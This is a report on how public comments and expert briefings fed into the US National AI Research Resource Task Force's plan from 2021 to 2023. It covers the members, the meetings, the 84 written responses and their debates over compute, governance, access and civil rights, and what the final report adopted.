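# Public input to the US National AI Research Resource Task Force, 2021 to 2023

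## The task force, its mandate and its first seven public meetings

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a proposal for a shared pool of computing power, data, software and training for AI researchers and students across the United States. Congress ordered a plan for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the NAIRR Task Force, a twelve-member federal advisory committee, wrote one between June 2021 and January 2023. The Task Force held eleven open meetings, twice asked the public for written comments, and ran one listening session. It also heard from several dozen experts it had chosen, which makes it harder to tell what the uninvited public contributed.

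Training a modern AI model takes large amounts of data and computing power, and by 2021 a small number of institutions held most of both. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force's final report, identifies these institutions as large private firms, well-resourced universities and the national laboratories. It quotes published estimates of about $50,000 to train a language model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. Few university departments could pay for work on that scale, and the Task Force described a "brain drain" of researchers to the companies that could.

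The members connected this to who does AI research. Of the US residents who earned AI doctorates in 2020, about 7 percent were Hispanic and 2 percent Black, and the members argued that so narrow a field misses ideas and contributes to biased systems. This part of the case is weaker, because compute is only one of many things that affect who finishes a doctorate. But it probably helps explain why the Task Force sought speakers at historically Black colleges twice in its first year.

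The idea of a national AI research resource predated the Task Force. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who co-directed Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), were among the first to call for one, in late 2019. According to HAI, the institute then worked with 22 universities and with lawmakers of both parties to get the idea into legislation.

### What Congress asked for

Congress gave the Task Force two jobs, which now appear in the U.S. Code. It had to investigate the "feasibility and advisability" of a NAIRR, and it had to propose a roadmap for establishing and sustaining one. The roadmap had to cover nine elements, lettered A to I, which come down to these matters:

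- what the NAIRR is for, with goals and measures of success (A)
- who runs it: a responsible agency or organisation and a governance structure (B), a way of setting strategy and sharing out resources (C), and the role of each agency, with milestones (I)
- what it contains: computing that can grow with demand, curated datasets and the staff to look after them, teaching tools and a user portal (D), plus remedies for whatever keeps good government data from researchers (E)
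- how it guards against harm, through security and access controls (F) and through attention to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties (G)
- how it keeps going, on federal money and partnerships with the private sector (H)

Congress had included civil rights, government data, training and private partnerships in the mandate before anyone commented. If a commenter asked for privacy protections and the final plan has some, the match alone is therefore little evidence that the comment influenced the plan. A match on a specific mechanism that Congress had not mentioned is stronger evidence.

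Congress also required the Task Force to consult ten federal bodies, the National Academies, private industry, universities, "civil and disabilities rights organizations", and anyone else the members thought appropriate. The list does not include the general public, and nothing in that part of the Act required the Task Force to ask for written comments. Its interim report was due within a year of the members' appointment and its final report six months after that, and it would dissolve 90 days later. On the day of the first meeting, co-chair Erwin Gianchandani explained in Tech Brew's *What's on tap for the National AI Research Resource Task Force's first* (2021) that the Task Force's job was to plan the resource, which others would have to build.

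### The members and the rules they worked under

The Act reserved four seats each for federal agencies, universities and private organisations, and it limited all twelve to technical experts in AI or related subjects. Parker and Gianchandani, in *National AI Research Resource Task Force*, a slide presentation from September 2021, sorted the first members this way:

| Government | Universities | Private organisations |
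|---|---|---|
| Lynne Parker, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Julia Lane, New York University | Daniela Braga, DefinedCrowd |
| Erwin Gianchandani, National Science Foundation (NSF) | Fei-Fei Li, Stanford | Mark Dean, formerly IBM |
| Frederick Streitz, Department of Energy | Michael Norman, University of California, San Diego | Oren Etzioni, Allen Institute for AI |
| Elham Tabassi, National Institute of Standards and Technology | Dan Stanzione, University of Texas at Austin | Andrew Moore, Google Cloud |

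Parker and Gianchandani co-chaired the task force. In October 2021 Manish Parashar, who ran the NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, replaced Gianchandani as NSF co-chair. Members from outside government served without pay.

At least two members had a visible interest in the outcome. Li had campaigned for the resource before the Task Force began investigating whether it was advisable, and Moore worked for a company that sells cloud computing. Moore told FedScoop that none of the large AI companies thought a single firm should be the sole provider to academia. No member came from a civil rights organisation or a historically Black college, so people from those institutions could contribute only as guests or commenters.

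The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 required the Task Force to announce its meetings in advance in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, hold them in public and keep minutes. Interested people could attend, speak or file statements, within reasonable limits set by the government, but the Task Force had no duty to reply. The National Science Foundation's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Notice of Meeting* (2021) gave 34 days' notice of the first session. It included an email address for requesting a video link but offered no slot for speaking. Members nonetheless answered questions from the online audience at each of the four meetings from October 2021 to April 2022.

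People who missed a meeting had to rely on incomplete records. Kaye's (2021) freedom-of-information request, *NAIRR (Office of Science and Technology Policy (Executive Office of the President))*, asked OSTP for complete recordings. OSTP replied that technical difficulties had cut the video of the nearly six-hour October meeting to 3 hours and 16 minutes, and that no full transcripts existed. The White House published summaries after most of the meetings, but they describe panel discussions without attributing points to individual speakers.

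Invited briefings and open comments were both public, but the Task Force chose the subject and speaker for a briefing and gave the speaker the members' attention for part of an afternoon. Anyone could send a comment, as 84 people and organisations did in 2021, with no assurance that a member would take it up. Some organisations did both. Wright reported in *Third National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force Meeting* that Ian Foster, a council member of the Computing Community Consortium, had briefed the members on a recent white paper about a "national discovery cloud". The Consortium also filed a written response with two other computing associations. If an idea from such a group appears in the plan, readers cannot tell from the plan alone whether it came through a briefing or a comment.

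### July 2021 to May 2022

| Date | Main subjects | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2021 | Mandate; lessons from cloud computing pilots | 2 |
| 30 August 2021 | Goals, ownership, governance, compute | 10 |
| 25 October 2021 | Data, user portal, teaching tools | 10 |
| 13 December 2021 | Privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | 6 |
| 16 February 2022 | Needs of prospective users | 6 |
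| 8 April 2022 | Ethical review of research; draft interim report | 5 |
| 20 May 2022 | Vote on the interim report | 0 |

The first meeting was mostly orientation. Gianchandani shared early lessons from federal pilots that gave researchers access to commercial clouds, and two officials from the National Institutes of Health described STRIDES, a programme that connects the institutes' grant-holders with cloud companies. The members also discussed how to involve outsiders and, according to the White House summary, stressed the importance of the request for written comments, which had opened five days earlier.

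In August the Task Force discussed what the NAIRR should achieve and who should own it. Five speakers addressed its value and intended outcomes, three of them from historically Black institutions: Damian Clarke of Alabama A&M University, Deborah Dent of Jackson State University and Talitha Washington of the Atlanta University Center Consortium. Five other speakers ran or funded research computing, at places such as Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the San Diego Supercomputer Center. One of them, Parashar, became co-chair two months later.

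This meeting took place on 30 August, although the final report's list of speakers mistakenly dates it 20 August. The National Science Foundation's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force; Notice of Meeting* (2021), which the Federal Register printed on 4 August, scheduled it for 30 August, and the White House gave the same date afterwards.

At the October meeting, the members considered draft recommendations on compute. They agreed that the NAIRR should connect many computers under different owners rather than build one central machine, and that these should include both commercial clouds and machines at research sites. They also agreed that it should support a few very large AI problems and a great many ordinary users at the same time. Six outside experts, including Nancy Potok, a former chief statistician of the United States, then described what had worked and what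 had failed when they ran shared data collections, protected privacy in them, or tried to use government records. Four more experts, including one from a European computing federation and one from IBM, discussed portals and teaching materials. The audience asked questions on topics ranging from technical architecture to algorithmic accountability.

#### December 2021: privacy and civil rights

The December meeting opened with an argument about who should get access and which uses would be a proper way to spend public money. The members settled some matters left over from October. They wanted the NAIRR to vouch for the quality of its data and make that data easy to find. They also wanted it to catalogue and support testbeds (settings for testing and comparing AI systems) without taking money away from compute and data.

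The next panel covered privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Solon Barocas and danah boyd worked at Microsoft Research, and boyd had also founded Data & Society, a research institute on the social effects of technology. Lujo Bauer taught computer security at Carnegie Mellon University. Nicol Turner Lee came from the Brookings Institution, Deborah Raji from the Mozilla Foundation and Hannah Quay-de la Vallee from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. According to the White House summary, the panelists discussed building inclusive datasets and making equity a design principle from the start. They also suggested that the NAIRR could support impact assessments of new AI systems, which are structured studies of whom a system might harm.

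Data & Society and the Center for Democracy and Technology had both sent written comments before the 1 October deadline. The official summaries contain no explanation for the later invitations, so it is unclear whether commenting helped earn a seat on the panel. The public's questions at this meeting were more practical, covering how the NAIRR would fit with existing federal systems, whether it would offer ready-made cloud templates, and what it would do for businesses that federal agencies had certified.

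Four members (Braga, Etzioni, Parashar and Streitz) then formed a working group on privacy and civil rights, whose work is one of the better-documented cases of outside influence in the whole process. The group's draft slides, in the NAIRR Task Force's *National AI Research Resource Task Force* (2022), list as sources of advice the December panel and conversations on 26 January 2022 with Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute, Aaminah Norris of the Algorithmic Justice League and Harlan Yu of Upturn. These three organisations study or campaign against harms from automated systems. From the January conversations, the group noted a need for a repository recording the origin and condition of datasets, and for a way to retire bad ones. Three weeks later, its draft recommendations included an inventory of NAIRR datasets with their history and a list of retired datasets.

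The slides do not list the 84 written comments among the group's sources. Although the members may well have read them anyway, a reader can trace the experts' advice, but not the comments, into the draft.

#### February 2022: the people who would use it

That working group presented its draft on 16 February. It proposed including civil rights requirements in every user agreement and proposal evaluation, requiring users to complete training before getting access and every year afterwards, and having an Ethics Review Board review projects and their results. The members agreed on the main points, which were a transparent way of vetting research and datasets, regular reporting, and compulsory training. According to the White House account, this built on what the December speakers had said.

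The group working on security wanted tiers of access, with an open zone for all users and locked-down environments for sensitive data. It left open how to log what users do without making them worry about academic freedom.

The afternoon panel consisted of six potential users of the NAIRR. Kinnis Gosha taught computer science at Morehouse College and Carlos Theran-Suarez at Florida A&M University, both historically Black institutions. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University was a senior AI researcher, Susanta Ghosh of Michigan Technological University a mechanical engineer, and Gail Rosen of Drexel University an electrical and computer engineer. Rima Seiilova-Olson had co-founded Kintsugi, a start-up. They described what the resource could do for their research and for small companies trying to compete. They pressed for a broad definition of "user" and argued that places to run reproducible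 tests and experiments would be worth the investment.

The meeting ran for seven hours. The agenda allotted one hour to the six panellists, or ten minutes each if they split it evenly, and ten minutes to questions from the public. The members also took questions during discussions of budgeting, pricing and incentives for private partners, so the public had more than its ten minutes, but still far less time than the guests.

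Staff from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which supported the Task Force, warned the same day, while discussing advisory boards, that a few selected individuals may not fully represent the wider group they come from. The warning also applies to a panel of six prospective users.

#### April 2022: reviewing research for ethical risk

On 8 April the members worked through a draft of the interim report and heard from five more experts on how to vet research before it runs on public machines. Beena Ammanath led an AI institute at the consultancy Deloitte. The others were academics: Michael Bernstein of Stanford, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Beth Plale of Indiana University and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University. Narayanan had also co-signed a written comment the previous autumn.

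The White House listed their suggestions. The NAIRR could place ethical checks at several points in its governance, not only at the application stage. It could require algorithmic impact statements, in which researchers describe beforehand what their system might do to people, and give someone continuing responsibility for each dataset. It could also set up ethics and society review boards, which look at a project's possible effects on society, whereas the usual university ethics boards look at risks to study participants.

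The proposal for the ethics review that the Task Force went on to recommend predates this panel. The February slides already included the Ethics Review Board, and their timetable scheduled the first full draft of the interim report to reach members on 18 March, three weeks before the panel met. The April speakers may have sharpened the proposal or reassured the members about it.

The audience asked that day about public-private partnerships, access to data and intellectual property. The members agreed to seek wider reactions to the interim report through a second request for written comments, a listening session, and roundtables with federal agencies and foreign governments.

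The seventh meeting, on 20 May, had no speakers, and its only business was the vote on the interim report. The heads of NSF and OSTP told Congress, in the letter that opens the NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR TF Interim Report 2022* (2022), that the Task Force had held 7 public meetings, engaged with 39 experts and considered 84 written responses. The official speaker lists for these meetings also total 39, so the figure evidently counts invited briefers, including Parashar, who was a co-chair by then. It leaves out Crawford, Norris, Yu and the other specialists whom the working groups consulted outside the public meetings.

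## The 2021 request for information and its 84 responses

OSTP and NSF opened the written consultation on 23 July 2021 with a request for information, a public notice in which US agencies invite anyone to comment on stated questions. Such a notice creates no rule. The text in the Federal Register's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021) contains six questions:

1. Which options should the Task Force consider for any of the nine elements that Congress had listed?
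2. Which capabilities and services should come first?
3. How can the NAIRR reinforce ethical and responsible research, including on bias and civil rights?
4. What building blocks already exist?
5. What role should public-private partnerships play?
6. What would limit the NAIRR's ability to "democratize" AI research, and how could it overcome those limits?

OSTP and NSF restated in the notice that the Task Force had to investigate whether a NAIRR was advisable, but they did not ask the public that question. Respondents who opposed creating one had to make their case in response to other questions.

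The agencies asked for one response per person or institution, of no more than ten pages. They extended the deadline from 1 September to 1 October, which lengthened the response period from 40 days to 70. The extra month mattered to at least one respondent, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which based part of its criticism on slides and a summary from the Task Force's meeting of 30 August, two days before the original deadline.

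The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Science Foundation published the responses in *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021), a compilation of more than 630 pages with the same title as the notice. They counted 84 responses and considered only the first ten pages of each. Over a third of the responses in the compilation fill ten pages or more, so the limit probably excluded some detail.

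### Who responded

The figure of 84 is slightly uncertain. The compilation's table of contents has only 79 entries. The list in the NAIRR Task Force's final report has 84, not counting a line that reads "C-2", which looks like a stray page number.

That list includes six submissions missing from the table of contents, all under personal names: Amitha Domalpally and Roomasa Channa (jointly), Sean Ekins, Aishik Ghosh, Pila Ossorio, Joseph Sirintrapun and Steve Xiao. It omits the Data Foundation, which appears in the compilation. Together the two lists name 85 submissions.

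The 84 names in the final report sort roughly like this:

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business groups | 28 | Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Palantir, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| Universities, research centres and national laboratories | 19 | Carnegie Mellon, Stanford HAI, Argonne National Laboratory |
| Non-profit groups, think tanks and professional societies | 19 | ACLU, Partnership on AI, Atlantic Council |
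| People signing in their own names, alone or in groups | 16 | Kapoor, Kshirsagar and Narayanan |
| Federal bodies | 2 | NASA, staff of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration |

Some classifications are debatable. Engine, a non-profit that speaks for start-ups, is counted here as a business group, and the Energy Department's laboratories are counted as laboratories rather than federal bodies. However the responses are classified, few came from groups that mainly defend civil rights, privacy or consumers. The five that did were from the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Consumer Reports, and the AI Now Institute writing jointly with Data & Society.

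Many respondents had something to gain. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NVIDIA all sell cloud services or hardware that a NAIRR would need. Google and Stanford HAI both responded while Andrew Moore of Google and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford HAI sat on the Task Force. Ian Foster, the contact for Argonne's response, briefed the members 24 days after the deadline. AI Redefined, a Montreal company, wrote "N/A" under most of the headings and recommended its own software under the others.

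### Government machines or commercial cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) told the Task Force that its services could form the backbone of the NAIRR. It argued that researchers on a commercial cloud get new equipment quickly, avoid large upfront costs, and benefit from security the provider has already built. It cited one group that had used 1.1 million virtual processors in a single AWS region to study language. AWS quoted no prices, which anyone choosing between renting and owning equipment would need.

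John Etchemendy of Stanford HAI had made a similar case to the magazine *Science* before the consultation opened. Etchemendy warned that a purpose-built supercomputer centre would be obsolete within a few years because the cloud companies were doing the innovating. AI Now and Data & Society quoted these remarks in their response.

Argonne National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory, argued for public machines. The department's laboratories had run supercomputers for outside scientists for decades and chose projects through open competition. They were also installing systems with tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. Argonne also argued that AI and simulation need to run close together, because researchers in fields such as climate science and drug design increasingly use AI to choose which simulation to run next, or train a model on a simulation's output.

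Anthropic, an AI safety and research company, opposed building a new government cloud. It proposed open bidding among several cloud companies every three to five years, along with a trial of the Energy Department's supercomputers. Anthropic suspected that researchers would find the supercomputers harder to use for frontier AI work, but admitted that it did not know. It wanted to measure how long experiments took to launch on each kind of system and use the results to guide later spending. This looks like the most useful of the three suggestions, since the trial would have tested the claims of both AWS and Argonne.

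The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, also favoured a mixture. It wanted to expand CloudBank, an NSF programme that negotiates cloud prices for researchers, and to add public machines such as Frontera at the University of Texas at Austin. It also backed a scheme for universities to lease each other their idle computers, though it conceded that nobody knew how much idle capacity there was. Two Task Force members worked at universities linked to these proposals. Dan Stanzione was at the University of Texas at Austin, and Michael Norman was at the University of California, San Diego, where an official had come up with the leasing idea.

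Respondents differed widely on how much computing the resource would need. Anthropic reported that it had several GPUs for each researcher, while the academic labs it spoke to sometimes had several researchers for each GPU. In the long term, it ideally wanted 100,000 GPUs comparable to NVIDIA's A100 and a million ordinary processors. For comparison, Canada's national platform offered 2,610 GPUs in 2021, enough to meet 22 percent of what researchers had requested. CSET thought that matching the largest private models would cost "as much as several million dollars", which it considered cheap compared with a particle accelerator. CSET seems to have had in mind the computing for a single model, and Anthropic a facility for the whole country.

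### Who should run it and who may use it

Respondents tended to nominate the agency they already worked with. Argonne proposed its parent, the Energy Department, citing the department's experience with large facilities and its formal system for delivering big projects on budget. AWS preferred NSF, which already bought cloud computing through partnerships with commercial providers. Accenture, a consultancy that sponsored one of NSF's AI research institutes, urged close coordination with the institutes. These ties don't make the arguments wrong, since Argonne did have a record of running shared machines and NSF did have experience of giving grants to universities. CSET nominated the federal programme that coordinates computing research across agencies, saying that it already oversaw CloudBank.

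Anthropic did not recommend a particular agency and focused on how to allocate computing resources. It proposed that about 70 percent of the funds go to ordinary projects from any US university and about 30 percent to a few very large projects. From the second year, 10 percent of grant money would go to lead researchers who had not received a NAIRR grant before. Researchers would choose their own topics, at least at first. The Center for Democracy and Technology asked for a way for people to appeal if the NAIRR turned them away.

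Respondents disagreed more sharply about access for businesses. Engine wanted start-ups to be able to use the resource for commercial purposes. By its figures, an average start-up at the earliest funding stage had about $55,000 a month to spend on everything. Engine also pointed out that Representative Anna Eshoo had told the House that the resource was for "American universities and companies". CSET went further and gave entrepreneurs top priority, ahead of academic researchers, because start-ups need computing to build the prototypes that they need to raise money. It acknowledged that entrepreneurs were also the riskiest users, with no university ethics board to check their plans. It suggested that an independent trust could hold a small share in companies that had used the NAIRR to grow, and put the proceeds towards computing costs.

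Anthropic proposed grants only for researchers at US academic institutions, while civil society groups wanted to widen access to people who investigate AI systems from outside. The Center for Democracy and Technology wanted access for journalists and advocacy groups, because communities harmed by an algorithm would otherwise depend on academics who may have other priorities. It also wanted training for people in fields such as nursing and teaching, because recruiting from computer science departments would reproduce their lack of diversity.

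### Government data, privacy and civil rights

Accenture thought the main purpose of the NAIRR should be to get government and industry to share data, and proposed rewarding agencies that shared theirs by supporting their AI budget requests. CSET wanted an executive order requiring agencies to identify data they could publish without exposing secrets or personal information, and new federal staff to clean up that data for them. Argonne illustrated the practical obstacle with NASA's satellite images. Researchers could easily download single files, but could not readily train a model on a whole collection, which might run to a petabyte (a million gigabytes). Storing the images next to the computers would fix that.

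Satellite images raise few privacy problems, and CSET had excluded personal information from its order, which narrows the dispute. Records about people are harder. AI Now and Data & Society argued that even anonymised records carry risks, that techniques for protecting them worked better in theory than in practice, and that no country had a working model to copy. They wanted the NAIRR to pause until someone had solved these problems. They also doubted that ethics rules on access would be enough, because a company could use a model trained on the NAIRR for a quite different purpose.

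The ACLU wanted more access to some of the most sensitive data. It asked that the NAIRR require datasets from public agencies that build predictive models, including models that help decide who stays in jail before trial and which families child welfare officers investigate. Outsiders could then check the models for discrimination, which would require data on people's race and gender, where the law allowed it. In return, contributors and users would have to assess the effects on civil rights and publish the assessments. The ACLU did not claim that such safeguards were reliable, and cited Duke University's collection of images for tracking people on video, which researchers kept using after Duke withdrew it.

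Other groups offered specific checks:

- The Center for Democracy and Technology asked for a human rights impact assessment of the NAIRR before it opened and regularly afterwards, and for an audit of every dataset for bias. It warned that crude corrections can backfire: deleting unfairly low test scores of students of colour would leave a dataset that contains less about those students.
- EPIC wanted the assessment of privacy and civil rights to come before every other service. It recommended a questionnaire like Canada's, in which public bodies must explain what an AI system decides, about whom, and whether it replaces a human.
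- Anthropic pointed to a Stanford board that makes researchers consider the possible harms of their work before they receive funding. The Task Force heard from one of the people behind that board, Michael Bernstein, the following April.
- The Alexandria Archive Institute, which publishes archaeological data, asked for Indigenous communities to have authority over data about them. It also wanted a way to retire datasets. The Task Force's working group later credited that idea to conversations in January 2022, but the institute had put it in writing in September 2021.

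The ACLU also complained that the Task Force's members and early speakers had too little expertise in civil rights, and that the working group on the subject would start only in the last stage of the assessment. It named ten organisations that the Task Force could consult. One, the Center for Democracy and Technology, had a speaker on the December panel, and three others (AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and Upturn) were the groups that the working group consulted in January. The overlap suggests that the ACLU's list may have influenced these choices, but all four organisations were prominent in the field, and the members could easily have thought of them on their own.

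### Whether the NAIRR would strengthen the largest companies

AI Now and Data & Society were the most hostile critics. They agreed with the Task Force that a handful of companies controlled the computing power and data behind modern AI, but concluded that a NAIRR would make this worse. They argued that nobody could soon build computing on that scale without those companies, which also owned the software tools that shape how researchers work. A public programme would therefore rent from them, and "democratizing" AI would mean paying the dominant firms to expand. The companies would also become harder to regulate as more researchers were trained on their systems and more public money was invested in them.

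They advised the Task Force to recommend against shared infrastructure altogether. They said the money could instead pay for scholarships, research on the social effects of AI, and public forums where the communities most harmed by AI systems would have a say in whether and how to use them. They also wanted NSF to stop funding its AI institutes jointly with companies. They dismissed the argument that the US needed a NAIRR to compete with China, and saw that argument as serving technology companies and defence contractors.

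Supporters saw the same concentration of power but drew the opposite conclusion. CSET called start-ups "a politically neutral way" of challenging dominant firms, and Engine expected cheaper research to increase competition. Anthropic argued that academics who could build models on the scale of industry's could replicate the companies' systems, "and therefore, critique and analyze" them. It also expected that using several cloud providers at once would make them compete for the contract.

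A NAIRR could let more people study AI and still send most of its budget to a few suppliers. The critics' claim that there was no alternative to the technology companies' platforms is the most open to question, because the Energy Department's laboratories already ran large machines of their own. But the laboratories also relied on industry. Argonne described multiyear partnerships in which the government pays manufacturers to develop the technology for each new supercomputer. Anthropic's doubts about how usable the laboratories' machines were also lend the critics some support.

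Start-ups may not check the large companies as hoped. The Enterprise Neurosystem, an open-source group of companies and universities that supported the NAIRR, described how established firms buy successful start-ups and scale up their ideas, which it regarded as a sign of a healthy system. If that is the usual outcome, public computing for start-ups would partly benefit those established firms.

Two of the civil liberties groups stopped short of outright rejection. EPIC wanted partnerships with companies to be "extremely limited", with strict controls on their influence and access to government data. The ACLU acknowledged that a shared resource might have value but thought the Task Force was focusing on the wrong shortage. It believed under-represented researchers mostly lacked real-world data that companies and agencies did not share, and that buying more processors would do little to change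 that.

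## The last four meetings and what the final plan took from the comments

The Task Force published its interim report on 25 May 2022 and took written comments on it until 30 June. The agencies opened this second round with *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), in which they promised that the comments would "inform" the choice of options for the final plan. The Task Force later listed 24 respondents, compared with 84 the year before. At least ten of them had also written in 2021, including Anthropic, Engine, EPIC and Stanford HAI. The ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, AI Now, Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not write again. The Task Force also scheduled a two-hour listening session for 23 June, but only eight people spoke and it ended after about 55 minutes.

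### From July to October 2022

The co-chairs opened the meeting of 25 July by summarising the written comments, the listening session and a discussion among federal agencies. The White House (2022) published accounts of this meeting and the next two, and only the July account mentions the written comments. It gives the number of responses and the sectors they came from, but not what respondents asked for or whether any member took up a point.

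The members then discussed how to build the NAIRR, including how large a budget it needed, which datasets to admit and what new legal powers it might require. Six guests described what their governments or organisations had learned from similar efforts. Five were officials from Brazil, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and one came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Their advice is hard to find in the final plan, which cites none of these countries' programmes as a model and puts off international cooperation until the NAIRR is fully running.

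Tess deBlanc-Knowles of OSTP, who had replaced Lynne Parker as co-chair in August, joined the meeting of 12 September. According to the White House, the members agreed that researchers should be able to apply with or without existing federal funding, and for small experiments as well as large projects. Five federal officials spoke about programmes that the NAIRR could duplicate without coordination. One was the National Secure Data Service, which Congress had just ordered NSF to build as a trial system for linking confidential government records. The final plan does follow the discussion on this point, sending researchers who want confidential federal statistics through the government's existing application process instead of creating a second one.

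The meeting of 21 October dealt with the timetable, security and the choice of a lead agency. Members liked the idea of a pilot that would lend out existing machines while the full system was being built. They weighed several tiers of security against an open system with one secure layer, and discussed pairing a single administrative home with a committee of agencies. The White House (2022) recorded that the audience asked about the pilot, the role of small businesses in developing the user portal, and avoiding dependence on one vendor.

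### The vote and the plan

The National Science Foundation (NSF) first scheduled the final vote for a one-hour meeting on 7 December 2022, but the members voted on 13 January 2023. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) reports that a majority approved the plan but doesn't give a count. DeBlanc-Knowles conceded at the meeting that there were "perhaps even some items that we missed". When the report came out later that month, NSF described the process behind it as rigorous and open.

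The members also split over which agency should be the administrative home. The Task Force recommended NSF "by majority opinion", citing its ties to researchers in every field and its experience funding shared computing. The report does not identify the dissenters or the agency they preferred. In public comments in 2021, Argonne had argued for the Energy Department and AWS for NSF. NSF had co-chaired the Task Force throughout.

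Under the plan, NSF would fund and supervise the Operating Entity, a non-governmental organisation that would run the NAIRR day to day. A Steering Committee of senior officials from several agencies would set its direction. Universities, national laboratories and companies would supply computing, data and training, with funding from whichever agencies chose to support them. The Operating Entity would not own most of the computers. The plan also called for an outside evaluator, a committee of users, and advisory boards on science, technology and ethics.

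The members estimated the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years: $2.25 billion for the resources, $370 million for the Operating Entity and $30 million for the evaluator. They started with one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021 and adjusted it for unmet demand, which gave a little over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or roughly $53,000 each. They then added data, software and training, and assumed that the field would keep growing quickly. They did not give a growth rate, so readers can't check how they got from $1 billion to $2.25 billion.

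### Requests and outcomes

The table below compares requests from the two rounds of comments with the wording of the final plan. The second column is based on the executive summary of the NAIRR Task Force's interim report, so details missing from that column may still appear in the report's chapters. "Absent" means that the final plan neither takes up the request nor rejects it.

| Request | Interim summary, May 2022 | Final report, January 2023 | Result |
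|---|---|---|---|
| A cost figure | None | About $2.6 billion over six years | Adopted |
| Draft legislation | None | A complete bill in an appendix | Adopted |
| A staged start | A roadmap to follow | Four phases and an optional pilot | Adopted |
| Capacity for very large models | A mix of machines, with no model size | At least one machine able to train a model with a trillion parameters | Adopted |
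| Access to models that others have trained | Not mentioned | Users can share models; no controlled interface for studying ones they cannot download | Partly adopted |
| Review that tightens with compute | "Lightweight where possible" | Stricter review for larger requests, mainly of merit and need | Partly adopted |
| No non-governmental operator (EPIC) | A non-governmental operator under a board of governors | A non-governmental operator under a federal Steering Committee | Not adopted |
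| Ethical review of research | A process to vet all research and resources | The same aim, with criteria to follow and a board that advises | Partly adopted |
| Access for start-ups | Researchers and students | Start-ups with federal grants; others may buy time | Partly adopted |
| Appeals against refused access (Center for Democracy and Technology) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Absent |
| No shared infrastructure at all (AI Now and Data & Society) | Build it | "Feasible and advisable" | Not adopted |

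The plan commits more firmly to total computing capacity than to a single machine for the largest models. At full capacity, the NAIRR would offer 140 to 180 million hours on machines with four GPUs each. If those are annual figures, they equal roughly 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs running continuously, not far below the 100,000 that Anthropic had wanted in 2021. The members said only that a single machine for the largest models should "preferably" be available at launch. Their draft bill required a large supercomputer for machine learning but dropped the trillion-parameter test.

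The final plan covers pre-trained models only briefly. Researchers could exchange them through an "AI data commons", a shared library that users maintain, and companies could contribute models in return for access to NAIRR resources. But the plan does not provide for structured access, in which researchers study a model through a controlled interface without being able to download it. This omission matters most for models whose owners would never put them in a shared library.

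The plan's stricter review of larger requests mostly serves to ration computing, not to ensure safety. Staff would decide on requests for about $1,000 of computing within two weeks, using a simple form. Larger projects would need a full proposal, which expert panels would review every quarter. The panels would consider the planned work, its funding and an estimate of the computing involved. A project's possible dangers fall under the separate ethics criteria, which do not become stricter as the amount of computing rises. Agencies would also allocate part of the capacity themselves, with latitude in how they chose.

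Start-ups did better in the draft bill than in the main text. The plan gives academic researchers priority, the reverse of what CSET had proposed, and among companies it gives ordinary access only to small firms that already hold federal grants. The members added a waiver to the bill so that firms backed by venture capital could still count as small businesses. Without it, federal rules would often have excluded the kind of company that Engine speaks for. Small firms with federal grants could also be exempt from the requirement to release their software openly.

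EPIC, which had opposed a non-governmental operator, did not get its way, but federal control did increase. The interim report had placed the operator under a board of governors. The members dropped that board because they feared that it and the Steering Committee might give conflicting orders. Instead, they made the operator answer to the Steering Committee through an office of federal staff inside NSF. They defended a non-governmental operator by arguing that it could keep expert staff and make contracts more flexibly. None of this is presented as a response to EPIC.

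The final report softened one ethics proposal by replacing the Ethics *Review* Board, which the working group on privacy and civil rights had suggested in February 2022, with an Ethics *Advisory* Board. The new board would help write the criteria for judging research, look into how award-holders used the NAIRR, and hear complaints, but the plan gives it no power to stop a project. The report kept the February draft's compulsory yearly training and its record of retired datasets, which became an archive that researchers could use to study bias.

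The members also decided how the public would be heard once the NAIRR existed. The Operating Entity would take public advice on its first policies, and the measures of the NAIRR's performance would be open to public comment. Anyone could report a breach of research standards, including anonymously. But the draft bill exempts the advisory boards from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law that had required the Task Force to meet in public. The boards would only have to disclose, once a year, their members, meeting dates, formal documents and summaries of their recommendations.

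### Where else the ideas could have come from

Where the final plan matches a comment, the members may have reached the same position without the comment's influence. Better evidence of influence would be a credit in the text, or a change after May 2022 towards an unusual request with no other likely source.

The NAIRR Task Force did not credit any of its recommendations to a named comment. The final plan's endnotes cite laws, federal documents, surveys and scholarship. They cite writing by Kate Crawford of AI Now as evidence of bias and unequal access to AI, although the Task Force's members rejected AI Now's advice not to build a NAIRR.

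The Task Force would probably have produced the cost figure, the bill and the timetable even without the public comments, although all three appeared after the comments arrived. Congress had ordered it to provide milestones and a plan for federal funding, and the interim report had already promised a detailed roadmap.

Other matches have strong rivals:

- For the trillion-parameter machine, the members could look at the industry. They noted that Google had already built a model of 1.6 trillion parameters and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence one of 1.75 trillion.
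- For the Steering Committee, they cited a 1999 study by the National Research Council of how several agencies share large scientific facilities.
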